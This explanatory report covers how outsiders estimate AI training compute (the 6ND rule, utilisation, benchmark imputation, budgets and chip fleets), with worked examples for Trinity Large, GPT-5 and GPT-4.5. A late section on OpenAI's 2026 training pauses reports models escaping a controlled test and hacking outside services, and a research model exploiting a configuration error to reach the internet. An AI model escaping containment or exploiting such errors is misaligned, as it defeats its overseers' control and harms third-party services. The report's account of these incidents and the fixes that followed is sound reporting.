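Nearly all of a language model's parameters are entries in large tables called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by a matrix. For each token, this forward calculation takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

The training procedure then measures how wrong the model's prediction was and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it starts from *g*, a list of numbers that describes how the error would change if the layer's output changed. From this it calculates how the error depends on the layer's input, which it needs for the layer before, and how the error depends on each parameter. Both are matrix calculations of the same size as the forward one:

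$$\underbrace{Wx}_{\text{output: 2}} \qquad \underbrace{W^{\mathsf T}g}_{\text{input's effect: 2}} \qquad \underbrace{g\,x^{\mathsf T}}_{\text{parameters' effect: 2}}$$

That makes six operations per parameter for each token. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens,

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*NITP* (2026), a paper on pre-training methods, credits the approximation to Kaplan and colleagues (2020). *D* includes every pass over the data, so training on the same text twice doubles the compute.

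The original Transformer of 2017 provides a check on the rule. It had about 210 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 9.5e18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count of the operations gives 7.0e18. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in the tables that convert words into numbers, because the computer only looks up rows in these tables and does no arithmetic with them. Without these parameters, the rule gives 6.8e18, within 3% of Epoch AI's count. In large models, these tables are a small share of the total.

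The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), researchers trained the same 259-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, using sequences of different lengths. The rule gives 1.6e19 FLOP in every case, but training took 27.9 chip-hours with sequences of 512 tokens and 83.4 with sequences of about 32,000. The effect is weaker in large models, because doubling the width of each layer roughly quadruples its parameters but only doubles the work of comparing tokens.

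### Why only active parameters count

A sparse model runs only some of its experts on each token, so *N* has to be the number of active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token. Using the total for *N* would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 33.

Sparse models take longer to train than the rule suggests, because chips spend time sending tokens to the right experts. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared models of matched size and training length. Models with 32 experts needed 1.69 times as many chip-hours as models with one, and average utilisation fell from 35.7% to 22.0%. This affects estimates based on hardware but not the number of useful operations. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, multiplies its figures for sparse models by 1.5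 to allow for such overheads. That makes sense for energy, but it would overstate training compute.

Some newer designs don't fit the rule of six operations per parameter per token. One part of the model in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) runs once per chunk of several tokens, so each of its parameters accounts for fewer than six operations per token. The report counts the operations for each part separately.

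### Trinity Large, counted both ways

Trinity Large is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The American start-up Arcee AI released it in early 2026. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. The rule gives

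$$6 \times 1.3\times10^{10} \times 1.7\times10^{13} \approx 1.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For the hardware equation, the technical report gives the number of chips, 2,048 Nvidia B300s, but not the duration. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that "Pre-training was 33 days", which makes 1.62 million chip-hours. Reflection gives a 16-bit peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s for the closely related GB300. At that speed, the cluster could have performed 1.3e25 FLOP in 33 days. Assuming 40% utilisation would have given an estimate of 5.3e24 FLOP, four times the estimate from the model's size and data.

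The utilisation must be wrong, since Arcee published the other inputs and the peak speed is known to within about a tenth. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the peak speed at 2.5e15 for GB300s. Dividing 1.3e24 by 1.3e25 gives an overall utilisation of about 10%, even lower than Beam's 13–14%.

Several things probably contributed. Trinity Large uses only 4 of 256 experts per layer for each token, half as many as Beam, so its chips do even less arithmetic for the data they move. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the run as one of the first large ones on B300s. The new chips had recurring faults, and some versions of the training software ran slowly on them. Arcee's first few attempts also failed because too many tokens went to a few experts, and the 33 days may include some of that lost time.

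To stabilise the run, Arcee made six changes at once, including a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. An outsider who knew only the original plan might have used the 8-bit peak and overestimated the total compute about eightfold.

The rule's omissions are too small to explain the gap. Three-quarters of the model's layers compare each token with at most the previous 4,096 tokens, and the rest with up to 8,192. Counting these comparisons adds no more than about 19% to the total, and accounting for the table that converts input tokens into numbers reduces it by up to 5%.

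When developers measure the speed of their chips instead of assuming it, the two methods agree closely. The chips that trained two small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averaged 382 and 415 trillion operations per second. Multiplying these speeds by the chip-hours gives a total within 7% of the rule's estimate for each model.

The same calculation shows how efficiently other developers used their chips. In the table, the figures for DeepSeek-V3, Olmo 3.1 and Apertus come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The figures for Solar Open, a South Korean model, are planned values from the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

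| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | 6 × N × D | Chip-hours | Implied utilisation (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3e24 | 1.62 million B300 | 10% |
| Solar Open (planned) | 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4e24 | 1.04 million B200 | 17% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion (all) | 6.1 trillion | 1.2e24 | 1.38 million H100 | 24% |
| Apertus | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 6.3e24 | 6 million H200 | 29% |
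| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 2.79 million H800 | 33% |

DeepSeek-V3 is also sparse, so sparsity alone doesn't limit a run to 10% utilisation. Olmo 3.1 used more chip time than DeepSeek's training would have needed for the same number of operations. Trinity Large used more chip time on B300s than Olmo 3.1 used on much slower H100s, for nearly the same total operations. Chip-hours are therefore a poor guide to FLOP unless the developer also publishes the utilisation.

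### Why the rule leaves out reinforcement learning

The rule assumes that the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text first. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which estimates the cost of each training stage for a small model, describes the steps. For each task, the model generates *K* attempts of *G* tokens each, which requires only forward calculations. The training procedure then updates the parameters using all *K* × *G* tokens. At two operations per parameter for generating and six for the update, one task takes

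$$2N \times KG + 6N \times KG = 8N \times KG$$

The formula uses the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the length of those attempts. Developers seldom publish these figures, and they cannot be worked out from the finished model. If a model the size of Trinity Large made 16 attempts at each of a million tasks and wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, this would take 1.7e22 FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training compute. With ten million tasks, the same number of attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt, it would take 8.3e23 FLOP, more than 60%.

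Published totals therefore often leave this stage out. The compute chart in *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, excludes reinforcement learning for that model. Its figures for other models come from public reports that don't all count the same stages. *Limite 1B* describes the rule's result as "an estimate, not a measured total".

### Guessing the size of a closed model

When a developer sells access to a model but keeps its size secret, the price gives a rough upper limit on the number of active parameters. OpenAI charged 62.5 cents per million input tokens for GPT-5 at its discounted rate for non-urgent work. Processing an input token requires only the forward calculation, which takes two operations per active parameter. If a Blackwell chip costs $3.20 an hour and performs 3e15 8-bit operations per second, 62.5 cents buys 2.1e18 operations, or 2.1e12 for each of the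 million tokens. That is enough for a model with about a trillion active parameters.

If the chip costs $8 an hour rather than $3.20, the limit falls to 420 billion parameters. If the chip costs $3.20 an hour but OpenAI spent only a tenth of the price it charges on chips, the model would have about 105 billion. A company can also sell below cost to gain customers, in which case the model could be larger than the upper limit. Prices are more informative when an outsider can compare them with what hosting companies charge for open-weight models of known size.

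A model's output speed also gives an upper limit on its number of active parameters, because the chips have to read those parameters from memory for every new token. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If a model generated 100 tokens per second on such a server and each parameter took up one byte, it could have at most about 270 billion active parameters. But outsiders don't know how many chips the company uses for each copy of the model. A company can also speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens, which the large one then checks together. Estimates based on speed can therefore make a large model look smaller than it is. They may also make a model look larger if crowded servers slow it down.

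### Guessing the amount of text

Outsiders usually estimate the number of training tokens from comparable models. The models in the table above trained on between 6 and 20 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists 36 trillion for the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3. Estimates for later models in a family often assume the same figure. *Limite 1B*, for example, uses Qwen3's 36 trillion for Qwen3.5, but notes that claims about the family as a whole imply larger amounts.

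OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows how wrong such a guess might be. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, it has about 5 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, but OpenAI published no token count. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed 3.0e24 FLOP, enough for 100 trillion tokens under the rule, which is nearly three times Qwen3's figure. At Trinity Large's 10% utilisation, the count would be 25 trillion, and lower still if some of the chip time went to reinforcement learning.

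Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 5e25 FLOP, a tenth of its figure for Grok 4. OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor its token count. The rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives 5e25 for 100 billion active parameters and 83 trillion tokens, for 200 billion and 42 trillion, or for 400 billion and 21 trillion. These combinations are all conceivable, but so are 50 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, which give 1.2e25, and 300 billion and 100 trillion, which give 1.8e26. The estimate is therefore best read as a judgement that GPT-5 was medium-sized by 2025 standards, and it could be several times too high or too low.

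Epoch AI acknowledges in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the exact numbers are uncertain, but considers it very likely that GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This ranking is based partly on what is known about GPT-4.5's hardware.

### Reading compute off test scores

Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, without guessing its size or the number of tokens it was trained on. Models trained with more compute generally do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI collected scores for models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. For a model whose compute was unknown, it used each curve to convert the model's score into a compute estimate, then took the median of those estimates. Filling in missing values from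 other data is called imputation.

A made-up benchmark shows how it works. Suppose that models trained with *C* FLOP answer a share *s* of the questions correctly, where

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log_{10} C - 24)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log_{10} C = 24 + \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

On this curve, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP scores 50%, and one trained with 1e25 scores 73%. A new model that scores 82% would have an estimated training compute of 3.3e25 FLOP. One more percentage point would raise the estimate by 17%, but at 95%, one more point would raise it by 71%, because the curve is almost flat there. A few badly worded questions could then change the estimate more than a real difference in training would. Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, unless the model is close to the top score on most of them.

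To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the others. It estimated 3.4e24 FLOP for Qwen-2, where the true figure was 3.0e24, and 4.6e24 for DeepSeek-V2, where the true figure was 1.0e24. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the error varied a good deal between models. The developers of all the tested models had published their compute, and the leading developers that keep theirs secret may train differently.

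GPT-4.5 shows how large the error can be for such a developer. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from test scores at 6.4e25 FLOP. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead used evidence about the cluster, which it estimated at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP, or about two to nine times the estimate from scores. If the estimate from scores were right, GPT-4.5 would have taken only slightly more compute than GPT-5.

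### The search for models above 1e25 FLOP

Epoch AI used test scores in its search for every model trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It reviewed recent releases from developers with enough hardware, the highest-scoring models on public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For lesser-known developers, it looked for scores at least as good as those of the weakest of three models known to be above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

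By mid-2025 the search had found 33 models that probably exceeded the threshold, and another 22 that Epoch AI thought were below it but couldn't confidently rule out. Epoch AI labelled only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For 7 of the 33, the compute figure comes from test scores, and another 8 have no figure.

Video models had no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared the quality of their output. Meta trained Movie Gen with slightly under 1e25 FLOP. Users preferred videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, and both companies had ample hardware, so Epoch AI judged that these models were probably above the threshold.

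Estimating compute from benchmark scores is better suited to judging whether a model exceeds 1e25 FLOP than to finding the largest training run. GPT-4.5 would be above that threshold even if its estimate were five times too high. Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6e25 FLOP, is less certain because an average-sized error could put it below.

### When scores and compute come apart

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Even so, it didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it had estimated from scores.

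Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. The small model can score better than its own training compute would suggest, because it benefits from the larger model's training. The curve then gives a compute estimate that is wrong for both models. Generating synthetic data also takes compute that an estimate can miss. DatologyAI, the company that prepared Trinity Large's training data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens with other models, and the 1.3e24 FLOP calculated above doesn't include that compute.

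Reinforcement learning causes the largest error. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. That figure is rough and varies between benchmarks, but it implies that a curve fitted to older models could overestimate a reasoning model's compute almost tenfold. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer questions, which raises their scores without any change in training. Epoch AI therefore doesn't use the method for models such as o1. Since most leading models are now reasoning models, the method no longer works for the models most likely to hold the record.

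Studies of how performance depends on compute have to exclude compute figures imputed from performance, because the argument would otherwise be circular. Suppose a developer finds a better algorithm and uses 1e25 FLOP to reach a score that used to take 3e25. Imputation would give 3e25 for the new model, so a researcher who plotted its score against that figure would find it on the old curve and wrongly conclude that algorithms hadn't improved. Epoch AI records how it estimated each figure in its database so that researchers can filter out the imputed ones.

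### What the confidence grades mean for comparisons

Epoch AI grades each entry Confident, Likely or Speculative. It expects 90% of true values to be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for Confident entries, a factor of 10 for Likely and a factor of 31 for Speculative. The grade applies to the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than the entry's grade.

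Epoch AI generally grades a compute estimate Confident if utilisation is the only value it had to guess. Trinity Large would have been an exception, because at an assumed 40% utilisation the hardware estimate is four times too high, which is outside the range for that grade.

A comparison between two runs is less certain than either estimate alone. Suppose the errors in two estimates of the same grade are independent and, on a logarithmic scale, normally distributed around zero. The typical error in their ratio is then √2 times as large on that scale. If the grade has factor *k*, one estimate must be *k* to the power √2 times the other for there to be a 95% chance that its run was larger.

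| Grade of both estimates | Ratio needed for 95% confidence | Chance the ranking is right if the estimates differ 2-fold | The same if they differ 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 4.7 | 77% | 99% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 26 | 64% | 88% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | about 130 | 59% | 78% |

Errors in compute estimates aren't always independent. Epoch AI based its estimate for Grok 4 on what it knew about Grok-3, so if one estimate is too high, the other probably is too. This makes the ranking of the two more reliable than it appears from the table. Errors are seldom linked in this way when the models come from different companies.

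Grok 4's training compute is estimated at 5e26 FLOP. To be 95% sure that another company's model used more, one would need an estimate for that model of at least 2.4e27 FLOP if both estimates were rated Confident, or 1.3e28 FLOP if both were rated only Likely. The higher figure is nearly three times what all of Colossus 2 could do in 100 days at 35% utilisation.

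## Why budgets and data-centre capacity do not settle the question

By late 2026, the leading developers could easily afford a record training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year at nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest known run, cost around $500 million, so Anthropic's spending that quarter would have covered almost 20 runs of that size. But a company can spend this much, and keep its chips running day and night, without carrying out a much larger run than Grok 4's. Most of the money and most of the chips go to other work, and a company that could carry out a record run may prefer a smaller one or have to postpone it.

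### The final run's share of research spending

Before a final training run, a developer pays for a lot of other computation. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on compute for research and development (R&D) went into the final runs of the models the companies released.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
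| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas and models that the companies never released.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the models that each company released about a quarter after the spending, since developers pay for training some months before a release. They converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and multiplied these by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The same number of operations costs 4.7 times as much at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour as at 35% and $1.50, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000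 times with different values. Each time, they applied one utilisation and one price to all the models, so errors in these two values don't cancel out between models.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its R&D total covers only computing services bought from other companies, not research on its own machines.

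OpenAI's 9.6% is less exact than it looks. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so the $1 billion was only part of it. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share about 7%.

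GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the cost of OpenAI's final training runs. Epoch AI's ranges for the model's cluster size and training time, combined with a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, give a middle estimate of about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion. The model therefore accounted for between 3% and 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for the year.

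The sample is small, with three companies covered for about a year each, and it includes only one leading developer, OpenAI. Denain and Wu expected companies further behind to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works instead of discovering it. MiniMax, which Anthropic says extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The evidence supports a rough figure of 10% to 25% for the share spent on final runs, but a leading developer's share in 2026 could well be outside that range.

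The definition of a final run also matters, because if OpenAI had trained a very large model in 2024 and kept it private, its cost would be in the other 90%. Denain and Wu think the companies' largest commercial models of 2025 were either public or built on the same base as public ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover models used only internally. The split makes R&D spending poor evidence for a record run but doesn't rule one out.

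Finally, these figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because chips used for experiments sit idle more often due to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs reached 35% utilisation and all other R&D only 20%, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI devoted to final runs would have paid for about 16% of the FLOP.

### From dollars to FLOP

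To convert a sum of money into FLOP, divide it by the price of a chip-hour and multiply by the useful operations a chip performs in an hour. At $2 per H100-hour, with 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation, $500 million gives

$$\frac{500{,}000{,}000}{2} \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 3{,}600 \approx 3.1\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The same calculation shows how large a single run each of several budgets could have paid for.

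| Spending | Amount | FLOP if it all went into one run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final runs, 2024 | $0.5 billion | 3.1e26 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 3.1e27 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | 5.6e27 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | 6.2e27 |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 (planned) | $50 billion | 3.1e28 |

Treating OpenAI's whole R&D budget for 2024 as the cost of one run would overstate that cost by a factor of ten. It would imply a run six times the size of Grok 4's, but GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest known model of the period, probably took about as much compute as Grok 4 or less.

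The price of a chip-hour is also uncertain. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. At $2.60 an hour instead of $2, every figure in the table would be 23% lower. Individual contracts can be much further from $2. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 856,000 H100-equivalents all year, nearly three times the roughly 300,000 in Colossus 1. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, but an outsider can't tell how large without knowing how much of Colossus 2 the deal includes.

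Announced commitments are even harder to convert. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. According to Epoch AI, the companies were aiming for about 1 gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips in 2026, so most of the money is for chips that will arrive later, if at all. The same is true of part of the big cloud companies' investment, which Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts at nearly $700 billion for 2026. The article also notes that some of this money pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance.

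Buying chips also has to be counted differently from renting them. A chip bought this year will work for several years, so dividing its purchase price by an hourly rent would count several years of computation as if it all happened this year.

### Who uses the chips

The size of a company's data centres is also limited evidence of the size of its training runs, because customers rent many of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. All except Meta rent some of their compute to others.

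Google owns the most computing power for machine learning, but says about half of it goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that use Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as those that recommend content. A 100-day run on DeepMind's estimated share of Google's chips at the end of 2025 would reach 4.7e27 FLOP, less than a third of the ceiling for all of Google's chips. Meta divides its chips similarly. Outsiders estimated in mid-2025 that about half went to its AI lab and half to recommendations, though Meta has since given AI research a higher priority.

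SpaceX also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and, according to Epoch AI, to Google. The chips Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 count toward the largest run Anthropic could carry out, not the largest SpaceXAI could. Counting them for both companies would overstate what the two could do.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute had together probably used less than half. Its September estimates for the same five total 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's working compute if chips take one quarter to enter service and 51% if they take two.

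OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's total computing power for AI. If both quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world's total triples, as Epoch AI expected, they will have 20–27% by the end of the year. Their spending has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's compute spending was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in his testimony, compared with about $16 billion in 2025.

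### How a developer divides its own share

Developers use much of their own capacity for inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, about a quarter of its compute budget, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between inference and R&D. Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on training and research, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of the company's projections. A developer can postpone an experiment more easily than it can turn away paying customers, so it can't freely move chips from inference to a training run.

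The R&D half then has to cover experiments, data generation and every model in development. A developer may train several large models at once, and a later section describes such a case at SpaceXAI.

Researchers also use finished models in their own work. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents (programs that write and test software on their own) a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, usage by a thousand researchers would cost as much as renting 12,500 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. The usage probably takes fewer chips than that, because OpenAI's prices include a profit. Even 12,500 H100s would be less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so this use alone hardly reduces the largest run OpenAI could carry out.

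Together, these divisions greatly reduce the compute available for final training runs. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 5.2e27 FLOP in 100 days. If half the chips were doing R&D, they could have performed 2.6e27 FLOP. If a tenth of that R&D compute went into final runs, as in 2024, those runs would have used about 2.5e26 FLOP, half of Grok 4's total.

The last step underestimates what a single run could use, because the tenth is an average over a whole year. If OpenAI spent all its money for final runs on one 100-day run, that run could use about 35% of the company's R&D capacity during that time. It would reach 9e26 FLOP, about a sixth of what the whole fleet could do.

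OpenAI's largest run so far used a similar share of its chips. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas and called this its largest training run ever. The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model, according to Nvidia's chief executive, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The PC Gamer article mentions 100,000 server racks at one point, but that must be a mistake, since each rack holds 72 chips and OpenAI had far fewer than 7.2 million.

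If each chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, 100,000 of them make 253,000, or about 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The fleet had probably grown by the time the run finished, which would make the share smaller. Unless the run used far more than the 100,000 chips OpenAI mentioned, at least 85% of the fleet was doing something else during the largest run in the company's history.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

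A developer with enough money and chips for a larger run may still decide against it. OpenAI's R&D spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Epoch AI attributes the decision mainly to the returns from reinforcement learning. Suppose a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine, a typical ratio before reasoning models. Tripling the refinement adds $4 million, while tripling the pre-training adds $400 million. Epoch AI argues that, with the techniques researchers developed around September 2024, tripling the refinement was at least as useful as tripling the pre-training. A company in that position should improve its reinforcement learning before it pays for a larger pre-training run.

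Applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself might have produced an even better model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't do this because reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which cost more on a large model because it has to generate all the attempts. OpenAI would also have needed more training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

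OpenAI hasn't confirmed this account, and a shortage of chips could explain part of the decision. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP, which would have continued the growth from one GPT generation to the next, would have occupied around half of them for three months. Josh You thought this "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, OpenAI needed 44% of its compute to serve users, so such a run would have left about 6% for experiments.

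GPT-4.5 had also made a larger run look less attractive. You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The best models often weren't the ones with the most training compute. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 used about 24 times GPT-4's compute, but Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A company that wants the best product therefore has little reason to pursue the largest run for its own sake.

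Both explanations suggest that the preference for smaller runs was temporary. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, so a run of 1e27 FLOP would now use a much smaller share of it. Reinforcement learning also loses its price advantage as it grows, because once it costs as much as pre-training, tripling it costs as much as tripling pre-training. For these reasons, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run suggests that the prediction was right. On pre-training alone, You was more cautious and didn't expect a new run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

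### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A developer can also have the chips, money and intention to train a model and still not be training one. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller training and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

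For at least ten days in August, OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was possible but not under way. An outsider could not have learned this from the company's spending or from satellite images of its data centres. OpenAI's own wording leaves some doubt about whether the run had started earlier. In August the company called it "planned", which suggests that it hadn't begun, but in September it wrote of having "restarted" it. OpenAI published no chip count, duration or FLOP figure for the run.

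A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. Before that, it blocked their internet access, had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environment, and closed the several they found. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had stopped both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models.

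If the September pause also interrupted the large run, OpenAI could have trained for 23 days before the pause and 35 days after it, up to 5 November. That is 58 of the 69 days since the August restart, so an estimate that assumed continuous training would be 19% too high. OpenAI didn't announce the October restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had no public confirmation that it was training its largest models again.

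The incidents have also made reinforcement learning more expensive. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it checks, though this varies a good deal. If four-fifths of the chips in a run generate attempts, as in Reflection's Beam, monitoring adds about 16% to the chips the run needs. The extra chips cost money and use power but don't add to the model's training compute.

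### The pressure to use expensive chips

Companies nevertheless have strong reasons to keep their chips busy. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical 1-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the up-front cost comes to $7.6 billion a year, so switching everything off would save only about a tenth of the yearly cost. Developers that rent chips are in much the same position. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long-term contracts, so it presumably has to pay for most of them even when they are idle.

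A site like Colossus 2 is unlikely to stand idle for long, but its owner can recover the cost by serving customers or renting out chips as well as by training. Demand for both is high. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company has been looking widely for more capacity. This demand makes it expensive to leave chips idle, but also to use them for a record training run. A 100-day run on all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 would take 3.6 billion chip-hours, which SpaceX could otherwise rent out for $7.2 billion at $2 an hour.

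The pressure argument is stronger over several years than over a few months. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed, which left more compute available relative to the size of a run. Training runs could therefore grow very quickly once developers decided larger ones were worthwhile. This is a good reason to expect a new record at some point, but not a basis for predicting when.

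### When a budget is informative

Budgets are more useful for ruling out runs. A developer that spent its entire budget on one run couldn't perform more operations than the money would buy on very favourable terms. Suppose it paid only $1.50 per H100-hour and reached 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Each dollar would then buy 2.4e18 FLOP, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $210 million.

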